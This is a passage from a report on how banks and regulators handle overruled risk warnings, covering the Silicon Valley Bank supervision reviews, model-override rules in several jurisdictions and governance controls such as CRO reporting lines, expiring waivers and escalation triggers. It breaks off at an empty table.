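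Risk officers with little authority may also object less often. Suppose a successful objection saves the bank $10 million on average, but only one in ten succeeds. Each objection is then worth an average of $1 million to the bank, but the officer gets none of that money and has an unpleasant argument every time. After several defeats, the officer may object only to the most extreme positions. Senior managers will then hear fewer objections and may conclude that the bank has become safer.

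Sometimes nobody is sure who has the authority to decide. In an October 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that "long-standing uncertainty about decisionmaking authority" was one reason the Fed's staff were slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. She also argued that the Fed's many supervisory committees let people deflect responsibility and discouraged examiners from acting quickly, as Portfolio's *Gyökeresen átalakítják az amerikai bankok felügyeleti rendszerét* (2026) reports.

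Bowman is reorganising bank supervision under five regional heads, so this diagnosis supports a change she already wants, but it is still plausible. A committee can bring expertise that one examiner lacks, but if ten people must agree before anyone acts, each of them can delay a decision without having to justify refusing.

### Attitudes to numbers

Anette Mikes, a management scholar who studied risk departments at large banks, distinguishes between *quantitative enthusiasts* and *quantitative sceptics*. Enthusiasts take a model's output as decisive, so if VaR is over the limit, they conclude that the desk has too much risk and must reduce it. Sceptics treat the same figure as a reason to ask questions, and they give more weight to experience and to scenarios the model doesn't cover.

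Suppose a bank faces 30 real dangers in a year, and its models flag 20 of them along with 80 false alarms. Enthusiasts who act on every warning will deal with 20 dangers and make 80 needless cuts. Sceptics might spot 15 of the 20 flagged dangers and four of the ten that the models missed, and make only ten needless cuts. They would deal with 19 dangers, one fewer than the enthusiasts, and annoy the traders far less.

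The sceptics' advantage depends on their judgment staying independent. If traders talk them out of seven more real warnings, they will deal with only 12 dangers. Enthusiasts are harder to persuade, because a trader's confidence isn't an input to the model. But someone can change the model. If a new version flags only eight of the real dangers, enthusiasts will deal with eight and believe the bank has become safer.

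At JPMorgan, the Chief Investment Office was sceptical of the model that produced a high figure and accepted the one that halved its VaR. Neither consistent enthusiasm for models nor consistent scepticism explains both responses well. The convenience of the number seems to have mattered more than any general view of models, which again suggests the influence of incentives and authority. However, this single dispute is only weak evidence against Mikes's distinction between enthusiasts and sceptics, which describes how whole departments work.

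The people who can change the model need the closest supervision when a department is enthusiastic about it. If the department is sceptical of the model, somebody needs to check whether the dismissed warnings have anything in common other than coming from profitable desks.

### Fear of being wrong

Federal Reserve examiners had no share in SVB's profits and didn't work for its managers. If they gave way, profit-linked pay can't be the reason. They were outside supervisors, so the comparison with a bank's own risk officers is limited, but they faced a similar choice about when to insist that the bank change course.

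On 18 September 2026, Bowman announced the first findings of a review of SVB's failure by the consulting firm Starling. Supervisory staff "knew or should have known" about SVB's serious vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before it failed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling partly blamed a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right. Their inaction left SVB free to keep taking risks.

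It matters whether staff knew of a danger or only should have known, because those who knew and waited may have been afraid, while the others may simply have missed it. Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports the stronger version, that staff had identified the weaknesses by March 2022. In her October speech, Bowman said that supervisors knew about SVB's interest-rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed, which means by about June 2022, if not earlier. The Fed didn't release Starling's full report with the first findings, so outsiders couldn't check who knew what.

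The fear itself is easy to understand. Suppose an examiner's reputation would suffer ten points of damage from wrongly ordering a healthy bank to change course, and 20 points from failing to act on a bank that then collapsed. If p is the chance that the bank is in serious trouble, acting is better for the examiner's career when

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 10

This is true when p is above one-third. Suppose instead that five committee members share the blame for inaction, while the examiner alone takes the blame for a mistaken order. The examiner's penalty for inaction is then only four points, and the threshold rises to 71%. The deposit insurance fund bears losses when a bank fails, so it would have been better off if someone had acted at a much lower probability than either threshold.

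Starling's finding therefore fits Bowman's criticism of committees. It also suggests that fixed pay alone wouldn't stop risk officers from giving way, since they can still be punished more for a false alarm than for silence.

### The dispute between the two SVB reviews

Starling's findings contradict part of an earlier account. In 2023, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led an internal review by staff who had not supervised SVB. Barr told Congress in *Supervision And Regulation* that supervisors "did not fully appreciate" how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. He also concluded that when supervisors did find problems, they didn't make SVB fix them quickly enough (Federal Reserve, 2023). In his view, the Fed's looser rules for mid-sized banks, which followed a 2018 law, and a shift in its supervision policy had made its staff less assertive (Federal Reserve, 2023).

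Bowman said Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had caused the delays. Quarles had already rejected Barr's account in 2023, saying it offered "no evidence" that policy changes had prevented effective supervision (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Both reviews found that staff hesitated. Barr's also described supervisors who were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*. The reviews disagree about when the hesitation began. Barr's team wrote that staff felt they needed to collect "more evidence than in the past" before they acted, which implies that something had changed. Starling calls the culture long-standing, which implies that staff would have been slow even without that change.

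The Fed could test this by measuring how long examiners took to require a fix after finding a problem, comparing similar banks before and after 2018. A clear increase after 2018 would support Barr, while equally long delays before 2018 would support Starling. The comparison would have to allow for how serious the problems were, since examiners may take longer over complicated ones.

Bowman is right that Quarles left before SVB's problems were most obvious, but staff may keep habits they learned under a previous boss, so his influence could have lasted after he left. The lack of a directive doesn't rule out his influence either, because a leader can change a culture without issuing one. In 2018, Quarles called his effort to change the Fed's supervisory culture "the most consequential thing I do", according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal published by the Senate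 Banking Committee (2026).

A third review, by the Federal Reserve OIG, gives each side some support. It found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at SVB but didn't lower its overall rating until August 2022. According to Davis Polk (2023), a law firm that represents banks, the report doesn't list a less assertive culture under Quarles among the root causes, which favours Starling. Warren and Blumenthal point out that the same report named the looser rules as a contributing cause, which favours Barr. Both readings can be right, because looser rules can weaken supervision without making examiners less willing to confront a bank.

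Each review also supported the policy of the official behind it. Barr concluded that the Fed needed stronger supervision and regulation. Bowman voted for the looser rules in 2019. She later called for an independent review, in June 2023 according to *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026), and the Fed's supervision division hired Starling in response. Quarles chaired a report on bank supervision that Starling published in April 2026, while the firm was working on the SVB review. Warren and Blumenthal called this a clear conflict of interest and asked Bowman to end the review. When the findings came out, Warren said they appeared to "rewrite history".

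These ties are a good reason to want the evidence published, though they don't show that Starling is wrong. Barr's review was also limited, since his staff wrote it in less than seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve (2023) cautioned in the preface that longer work could lead to different conclusions. Starling's first findings don't yet add much new evidence. They assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews and leave new insights for later, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). So far, the two sides largely disagree about how to interpret the same record.

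Bowman said that supervisors issued 54 formal findings to SVB between 2019 and its failure, and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks. Yet supervisors told SVB in 2021 that its liquidity stress test was too mild. Bowman may regard a fault in a test as separate from the risk it measures. If so, the examiners seem to have been comfortable criticising the bank's procedures but reluctant to tell it that it was in danger. Criticising a procedure is safer for an examiner because anyone can check whether the procedure exists.

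### Whether the mistakes are clear only in hindsight

All of these inquiries began after large losses. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one warning that mattered from hundreds of others, and may then conclude that only fear or greed could have led anyone to ignore it.

The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* argues that some distance from the events allows a more objective assessment. Time may make people less defensive, but they still know that SVB failed. Claims that someone "should have known" are especially prone to hindsight bias. In March 2022, nobody could have known how far interest rates would rise or how large SVB's unrealised losses would become. Examiners could have known that SVB would be in trouble if rates rose a lot, since it had exceeded its own interest-rate limits a few months earlier. That was reason enough to press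 the bank for a plan, even if it wasn't enough to predict a collapse.

A bigger problem is that inquiries generally examine only the overrides that end in disaster. Suppose banks make 1,000 serious overrides, of which 900 are sound decisions with a 1% chance of disaster and 100 are careless ones with a 10% chance. On average, nine of the sound overrides and ten of the careless ones will end in disaster. Investigators will study those 19 cases and may find fault with all of them, although nine were sound. The other 981 overrides will leave no inquiry report, even though 90 of them were careless.

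A feature common among failed banks may be just as common among banks that survived. If the risk officer reported to the business in 16 of 20 failed banks and in 80% of the survivors, the reporting line doesn't help explain the failures. If only 40% of the survivors had that reporting line, banks with it were about six times as likely to fail as banks without it, assuming that failure is rare. Even that wouldn't prove that the reporting line caused the failures, because reckless managers may prefer a weak risk officer.

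The pay experiments largely avoid these problems because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and counted every breach, including the profitable ones. The evidence on pay is therefore the most reliable of the four, although it comes from laboratory studies of people who took risks rather than policed them. The case evidence is most convincing where the objection was available at the time. Bank of America had its own test results before the penalty, and JPMorgan's researchers had traced the $6.3 billion figure to new trades before most of the losses occurred.

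A bank could check whether hindsight is biasing its judgments of past overrides by removing the outcomes from a random sample of old override files and asking experienced risk officers from elsewhere to grade the decisions. If they criticise the profitable overrides about as often as the disastrous ones, the bank has been relying on luck more than its loss record suggests.

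## What regulators require when a warning is overruled

Outsiders can assess a bank's past overrides only if the bank kept a record of them. Several regulators require banks to record overrides of credit ratings. They have written much less about breached trading limits and financial-crime alerts. In April 2026, US regulators withdrew a passage on overrides that had been in place for 15 years.

### The American passage on overrides

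The withdrawn passage came from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC's text (2011) says that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output, and that each override is a sign that the model has limitations or isn't working as intended. Banks should document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they turn out. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve on it, the model probably needs revision.

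This applied to some risk limits as well as credit scores. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists "measuring compliance with internal limits" among the uses of models, a use that would cover the VaR model behind a trading limit.

However, the override rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer handles alerts. At the invented bank with 585 flags, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 84.6% of them, and the reviewer who missed 27 troubled borrowers dismissed 85%. A manager can distinguish the two only by checking the outcomes of the overrides.

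Treating a high override rate as a fault in the model is also risky, because a trading desk that disputes every breach will produce many overrides, and the bank may then loosen the model. The 2011 guidance offered some protection against this. Banks were to consider what motivated users' comments on a model and to seek criticism from people outside the business line. When a bank adjusted a model, it was to test the old and new versions against actual outcomes, and make further changes if the new one did no better.

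That advice didn't prevent the cases it seems to describe. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted the VaR model with the spreadsheet error less than a year after the guidance came out, although the guidance described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk". Silicon Valley Bank changed its deposit assumptions 11 years after the guidance came out, without back-testing its interest-rate model.

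### What replaced it

The replacement, SR 26-2, doesn't mention overrides. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still encourages managers to question unexpected results, recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened, and notes that good documentation helps a bank track exceptions. But it doesn't call for banks to record why staff set an output aside or to check whether they were right. It also drops the side-by-side test of old and new models and the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year.

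A bank that already tracks overrides can keep doing so as part of the continued monitoring that SR 26-2 recommends, but a bank that stops will face little pressure to start again. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

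An examiner who finds no override records must therefore show that their absence contributed to something unsafe, which is harder than pointing to a missing procedure. This requirement could help with the problem Bowman described at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners issued many findings but none on the bank's core risks. The requirement could also lead examiners to raise nothing until the danger is obvious.

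SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to govern them through their ordinary risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that scores payments for fraud but not to an AI agent that reads and closes the resulting alerts. The agencies planned to request public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

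SR 26-2 also excludes simple rule engines, so it probably wouldn't cover Bank of America's Event Processor. The agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on how model-risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems. Banks must report suspicious activity regardless of this guidance, as the Bank of America orders show. But a bank breaches that duty by failing to file a report, and it may miss thousands of reports before anyone notices that its staff or software closed the alerts wrongly.

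Even the definition of model risk fits wrongful overrides badly. SR 26-2 describes it as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. JPMorgan's traders acted in spite of the comprehensive risk measure, not in reliance on it, when they kept buying after the $6.3 billion figure. Guidance built on this definition mainly protects a bank from trusting a bad model, and does less to address staff ignoring a good one.

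### Who may overrule a model

Some other regulators set firmer rules on who can approve an override. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires approval at an appropriate level of authority, with an opinion from technical experts when necessary. If a business line wants an override, the risk management function must review it before it takes effect.

Reviewing an override in advance lets the risk function object while the exposure can still be avoided. This is practical for a loan or a limit breach, but not for a trader who has seconds to respond to a pop-up. A review also does not guarantee an objection, as happened when Credit Suisse used a milder scenario for Archegos.

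A 2008 Central Bank of Bahrain rule requires banks to identify the staff responsible for approving overrides of a credit rating model. Where a rating is based on expert judgment, the bank must also set out when officers may override the rating process, and to what extent.

The UK puts more weight on personal responsibility. Under SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk at banks, a firm should make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk. UK regulators can take action against senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run. This makes it harder for an executive to say that a committee was responsible. But the manager responsible for the framework may never see an individual override. Personal liability could also make managers too cautious, since it is much easier to blame them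 for dismissing a warning that proves correct than for refusing to allow a sound override.

### What the bank must record

Banks need to record changes to a model's inputs as well as its outputs, because staff can get the answer they want by altering what goes into the model. A loan officer, for example, can raise a sales forecast until the borrower passes, without changing the rating directly. Bahrain's rule requires banks to monitor cases where someone altered an input or excluded a variable. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to document and justify overrides of both inputs and outputs. If a bank treats each new forecast as an override, the officer must explain every one.

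US fair-lending examiners look at these records for a different reason, to see whether a lender bends its rules for some groups of customers more than others. According to *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, published by the compliance vendor Asurity, three of the eight underwriting risk factors in the examiners' procedures concern exceptions, including credit-score overrides. Examiners also consider how often a lender makes exceptions and how well it documents the reasons. An override can be unfair even if the borrower repays, so tracking defaults can't replace these records.

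Changing the model itself is harder to catch than overruling its warning, because the new output needs no override. The Reserve Bank of India has proposed some of the most detailed rules on such changes. Its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) would require a firm to assess and document the impact of any change before making it, keep a log of changes and approvals, and validate and approve the model again if the change is material.

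The firm itself would define "material", which leaves a loophole. Suppose a bank sets the threshold at a 10% change in VaR. Three successive changes that each lower VaR by 9% would together lower it by about 25%, and none would require a new validation. On the example desk, VaR would fall from $2.80 million to $2.11 million, under the $2.5 million limit. Measuring the total change since the last validation would close the loophole.

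### Whether anyone checks the results

Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own rating models to calculate capital must document overrides and analyse how the overridden ratings perform. Bahrain's rule is similar and specifies that banks must track overrides separately.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers with an average default rate of 2%, so it expects 200 defaults a year. Its officers override the model's ratings for 200 of these borrowers, lowering each one's estimated chance of default from 5% to 2%. If the model is right, ten of the 200 will default instead of the four the officers expect. The extra six would raise the bank's total from 200 to 206, which could easily be chance. But among the 200 overrides alone, ten defaults would be strong evidence against the officers' estimate, because if it were right and the loans were independent, ten or more would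 default less than 1% of the time.

It takes longer to judge individual officers. If ten officers each made 20 of these overrides, an officer whose borrowers each had a 5% chance of defaulting in the first year would have a 36% chance of seeing no defaults that year. A bank that wants to remove an officer's authority to override ratings will usually need several years of results, or will have to read the files.

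The Central Bank of the UAE requires firms to track when staff override a model and to limit how often they do so and by how much. If staff override a model frequently and materially, the firm can't treat it as fit for purpose and must recalibrate or replace it. This is much stricter than the 2011 American guidance, which called frequent overrides "often a sign" of a problem.

A strict limit on overrides prevents staff from quietly replacing a model with their own judgment. But a firm that recalibrates whenever its staff disagree with the model rewards persistent complaints, especially if the overrides mostly run in one direction. The CBUAE reduces this risk by requiring the development and validation teams to analyse the reasons for overrides and assess whether weaknesses in the model caused them. If they find no weakness, it makes sense to question the staff who frequently override the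 model.

Neither approach transfers easily to the other two kinds of warning. A cap on overrides makes no sense for an alert queue where 85% of the flags are false. A bank would need decades of serious limit breaches to learn from outcomes alone whether dismissing them was safe. Credit ratings produce thousands of results within a year or two, which may be why regulators wrote the clearest duties for them.

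### Who hears about it

A required record helps only if someone with authority reads it. At Silicon Valley Bank, reports of interest-rate breaches seem never to have gone beyond the board's risk committee.

Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validate models should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and should report to someone with enough influence to get problems fixed. One test of that influence is whether the bank has changed its models, or how it uses them, because of the validators' work. SR 26-2 still calls for effective challenge but drops most of this detail.

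Under India's draft, the board's risk management committee would review validation reports for high-risk models before approving their use, and would oversee any model that the firm had approved with exceptions. The firm would also periodically review its human oversight of AI, including overrides, incidents and near misses. Because it includes near misses, this review would cover decisions that inquiries into disasters leave out. But the draft doesn't require the firm to report the results to the board.

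Neither the American guidance nor the Indian draft requires a bank to tell its supervisor about an individual override, so a supervisor would learn of one only by asking for the records or after a loss.

### The right to overrule an AI system

Rules written for AI mostly deal with the opposite danger, that people will trust a system too much. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system. Overseers must also know about automation bias.

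Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system. This protects people such as loan applicants whom a system has wrongly refused, but it does little when the system is right. A lender whose staff reversed every refusal would still meet this requirement. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits and interpret its output correctly, which should prevent some mistaken overrides. But it doesn't require them to give a reason for an override or to check later whether they were right.

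The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes only a few from finance, mainly assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. It explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Trading limits, credit ratings for companies and anti-money-laundering alerts aren't on the list. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027.

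India's draft has a wider reach. It applies to banks, other lenders and credit information companies, and it counts decision rules and even a spreadsheet that sets loan prices as models if the firm relies on the result. SR 26-2 excludes many such tools. But the draft's provisions on overrides apply only to AI models. Firms would need ways to override or switch off those models, and staff with enough expertise to challenge them. They would also have to consider decision fatigue, which could lead a reviewer to accept a bad output or dismiss a valid alert.

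The draft could still change. The Reserve Bank of India published it on 24 June 2026 and allowed a month for comments, according to DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body for data protection.

Singapore has gone further by issuing final guidelines, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Firms have until October 2027 to set up basic governance and another year to meet the other requirements, including human oversight. Boards and senior managers must set up internal reporting of AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). MAS expects stronger controls where AI has a large effect on customers, as in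 credit decisions, and plans to consult on agentic AI in 2027.

The draft that MAS consulted on in November 2025 came closer to regulating overrides. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, it proposed that oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and that firms should document human interventions. These records would let a firm check whether staff had accepted false outputs or rejected true ones.

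### The duties compared

The table covers only the rules discussed here. "No specific duty" means that the rule has no requirement specifically for overriding that kind of warning. A firm may still break another law by ignoring the warning, as a bank does when it fails to report suspicious activity.

| Rules | Credit ratings | Market-risk limits | Financial-crime alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 to April 2026 | Document overrides, evaluate reasons, track results | Same for the model behind the limit | Same if a model raised the alert |
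| US guidance since April 2026 | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty; simple rule engines excluded |
| EU and Bahraini rules on ratings | Document or identify overrides, track results | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| UAE model rules | Approve, justify and limit overrides; risk function reviews business-line requests first | Same for the model behind the limit | Same if a model raised the alert |
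| UK SS1/23 | Named senior manager responsible for model risk | Same for the model behind the limit | Same if a model raised the alert |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Overseers able to reverse AI scores of individuals | No specific duty | No specific duty; fraud detection exempt |
| Indian draft, June 2026 | Ability to override AI, periodic review of overrides | Same if AI raised the warning | Same if AI raised the alert |
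| Singapore guidelines, phased in by October 2028 | Human oversight of AI, with stronger controls for credit decisions | Human oversight if AI raised the warning | Human oversight if AI raised the alert |

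## Governance structures that reduce wrongful overrides

Most regulators leave firms to design their own controls on overrides. The main statistical studies cover only the strength of the chief risk officer (CRO) and the board's oversight of risk. Support for other controls comes mostly from experiments on pay, individual cases and arithmetic.

### A CRO with direct access to the board

A chief risk officer (CRO) with direct access to the board can report a breach without the chief executive's permission. This addresses the problem at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, where the most senior risk manager reported to the executive responsible for the trades. Direct access is of little use if the chief executive can then dismiss the CRO. In Switzerland, FINMA's *Circular 2017/01 Corporate Governance Banks* (2017) gives the bank's governing body the power to appoint and remove the CRO.

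Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies that owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of each bank's risk function from six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether an independent director on it had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

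The study's main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% between 1995 and 2010. Banks whose risk functions were one standard deviation stronger had 5.4% lower tail risk, or an average fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When the study compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%, or a fall of about 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. These improvements are useful but wouldn't make a reckless bank safe.

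*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to at 85 US banks. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose CRO reported to the board had share returns 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower. But only seven of the CROs reported to the board and six to the chief executive. If one of the seven banks in the first group had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have dropped by ten points. The regression also included 16 variables, which is a lot for 85 banks.

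The same study found that having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each yearly meeting of the committee was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, banks with a committee outperformed those without one only if it met about seven or more times a year. The average committee met about four times.

Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful chief risk officer who cuts risk during a boom may leave shareholders with lower returns than they could get from a laxer competitor.

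### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may both take less risk and hire a powerful chief risk officer, so the officer may not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's lasting culture shapes both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk officers.

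Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant culture, but not of a change in culture, such as when a new chief executive who dislikes risk cuts positions and promotes the chief risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted the strength of each bank's risk function from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude to risk couldn't have caused those increases at other banks. Banks with stronger predicted risk functions still had lower tail risk.

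This method works only if changes at similar banks affected a bank's tail risk in no other way. Congress loosened restrictions on banks in 1999, so banks of similar size may have changed their businesses together, which would weaken the argument. The prediction was also only moderately strong, with a test statistic of 9.2 in the main regression, below the customary minimum of about ten. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations matter, but that changing attitudes to risk can't account for the whole association.

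Neither study observed overrides. Both used share prices or accounting results, which depend on many other decisions, so the link to wrongful overrides is an inference. The studies also don't identify which part of a strong risk function accounts for their results. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced their index with separate measures of the CRO's relative pay and the board's oversight, neither measure had a statistically significant link with tail risk within banks.

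The evidence on expert directors is mixed. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau and Thum (2024) recall their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. In the American sample, banks with more directors from finance tended to have lower returns in the crisis, though the difference was often too small to rule out chance. Directors who understand a risk may reduce it or be more willing to take it.

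### Who may decide

A firm can let anyone whose pay or targets depend on a position provide evidence about a warning, but bar them from closing it, granting a waiver, raising the limit or ordering a change to the model. The rule should also cover managers who can pressure whoever makes these decisions. The analyst who built JPMorgan's faulty VaR model worked under a trader who wanted it approved quickly.

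The pay experiments by Sheedy and colleagues support this rule. Its drawback is that the person deciding usually knows less about the position than the trader. A bank can reduce this disadvantage by hiring former traders as risk officers, but they are expensive and may still sympathise with their old colleagues.

A second approver helps mainly by catching the first one's mistakes. Suppose a risk officer wrongly approves 20% of unjustified requests to stay over a limit. If a second approver makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, 4% of those requests get through. If the second approver copies the first decision three times out of four and decides independently otherwise, 16% get through.

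Adding a second approver can let more unjustified overrides through if the first becomes less careful because someone else will check. Suppose the first wrongly approves 40% of unjustified requests, and the second, who usually copies the first, approves 80% of those. Then 32% get through, which is worse than having one approver who wrongly approves less than 32%. A bank can discourage copying by having the second approver decide from the same file before seeing the first decision. Two approvers will also refuse more sound requests. If each independently refuses 5% of them, almost 10% will be refused, so a bank should reserve the second approval for its larger exposures.

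### Waivers that expire and breaches that escalate

Adding an end date to a waiver is a small change, but it means the desk has to cut its position unless somebody renews the waiver. Without an end date, the desk keeps its position whenever the risk officer is too busy or timid to act.

Routine renewal can defeat the purpose of a temporary waiver. If a committee renews 90% of its two-week waivers each time, 53% of the original positions will still be over their limits after 12 weeks. To prevent this, a bank can require a more senior approver for each renewal. It should also cap the exposure at its level on the day of approval, so that the desk cannot add to it under the waiver. And it should count the days a desk has spent over its limit in the past 90 days, so that the desk cannot reset the count by dropping below the limit for an afternoon.

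With automatic escalation, software notifies the CRO whether or not the officer complains, so the officer doesn't have to accuse anyone or worry about raising a false alarm. Suppose the bank's software multiplies the percentage by which a desk exceeds its limit by the number of days it has done so, and notifies the CRO when the result reaches 100. It would report the example desk, which was 12% over, on the ninth day. It would have reported Archegos, whose measured exposure at Credit Suisse grew to more than 26 times its limit, on the first day at that level.

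Escalation can send a chief risk officer (CRO) more breaches than they can review properly. Credit Suisse's auditors counted about 1,000 open breaches in October 2020, and a CRO who received all of them would probably skim the list. A bank can estimate how many cases the CRO has time to read, perhaps five a week, and set the escalation trigger to match. But if serious breaches then stop reaching the CRO, the bank needs more senior risk staff rather than a higher trigger. Otherwise it will repeat Bank of America's mistake of fitting a threshold to its staffing.

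### A warning that Goldman Sachs acted on

Losses can reveal a danger before a trading desk breaches any risk limit. In 2006, Goldman Sachs had bet billions of dollars on US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). From September on, Goldman's mortgage managers and traders argued about whether to exit the bet or double it, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

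*Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* describes how Goldman noticed a problem with the position even though it was within the bank's risk limits. Goldman revalued its holdings at market prices every day, and in December the mortgage business began to report a pattern of daily losses. Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, read these figures himself and called a meeting of mortgage executives, traders and staff from the independent control and risk groups.

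Other records support much of this account. HousingWire, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reports ten consecutive days of trading losses and a mortgage risk analysis sent to both Viniar and the CRO. In a 7 December email included in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Footnote Exhibits*, mortgage head Daniel Sparks conceded that his traders had been too big and stubborn, but said he still had confidence in them. According to Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months*, the meeting took place on 14 December, and Sparks told his team the next day to reduce its holdings of risky loans.

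The people at the meeting agreed that recent losses and volatility justified a smaller position, though they didn't agree on where the mortgage market was heading. Goldman could therefore decide quickly and begin selling without first settling on a forecast.

A bank could adopt a rule that automatically calls a meeting when a desk loses money ten days in a row. A desk equally likely to gain or lose each day would trigger the rule by chance in about one year out of nine, so it would cause few unnecessary meetings. The rule also wouldn't depend on a senior executive happening to read the daily figures.

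Viniar was defending Goldman before a committee that was investigating it, and the Senate report describes a more aggressive strategy than his testimony does. Goldman twice bet heavily in 2007 that mortgage securities would fall, and its net position peaked at about $10 billion in February and $13.9 billion in June. In August, after a daily report showed a firm-wide VaR of $159 million, Viniar emailed senior risk executives: "No comment necessary. Get it down."

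Goldman's December 2006 decision looks sound mainly because it made sense given what the bank knew at the time. Its later results don't prove the decision was right. By Viniar's account, residential mortgages brought in less than $500 million in 2007, about 1% of the bank's net revenues, and lost money over 2007 and 2008 combined.

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), by supervisors from five countries, compares 11 large banks and securities firms. Those that had avoided the worst problems shared information more effectively across the firm, used a wide range of risk measures and could quickly change a model's assumptions when conditions changed. In the introductory letter, the supervisors name none of the firms and caution that the findings are their own judgments, based mainly on discussions with the firms,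 and that the crisis wasn't over. They already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, so hindsight may have influenced them.

### Blocks on adding risk

A hard block can stop an absurd order, as a limit on Citigroup's whole basket would have done. When a desk has breached its limit, a narrower block may be enough. The order system accepts trades that reduce the desk's position and rejects trades that increase it, so the exposure can't grow while people dispute the breach.

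A system that blocks trades should measure a position by its gross size, because a desk can describe almost any new trade as a hedge. JPMorgan's traders said their new positions would offset the old ones, and the portfolio tripled in size. But some new trades are hedges, so a risk officer outside the desk should be able to release a blocked trade within minutes. If the system delays 100 sound trades a year and each delay costs $20,000, the annual cost is $2 million. The system would break even by removing a 1% yearly chance of losing $200 million.

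### One artifact claim, from breach to look-back

When a trading desk claims that a model error caused a risk warning, the bank may fix the model and leave the position unchanged. To prevent this, the bank can have an independent validator rule on the claim and require the desk to cut or freeze the position in the meantime. If the validator doesn't rule by a set deadline, the warning stands.

Suppose the example desk's VaR is $2.80 million, above its $2.5 million limit, and the head of the desk blames a share split. One company has replaced each of its shares with two new ones at half the price, and the bank's price file shows this as a 50% fall in one day. That would inflate the system's volatility estimate, which is 1.2%.

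| Deadline | Person responsible | Action | Shares held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
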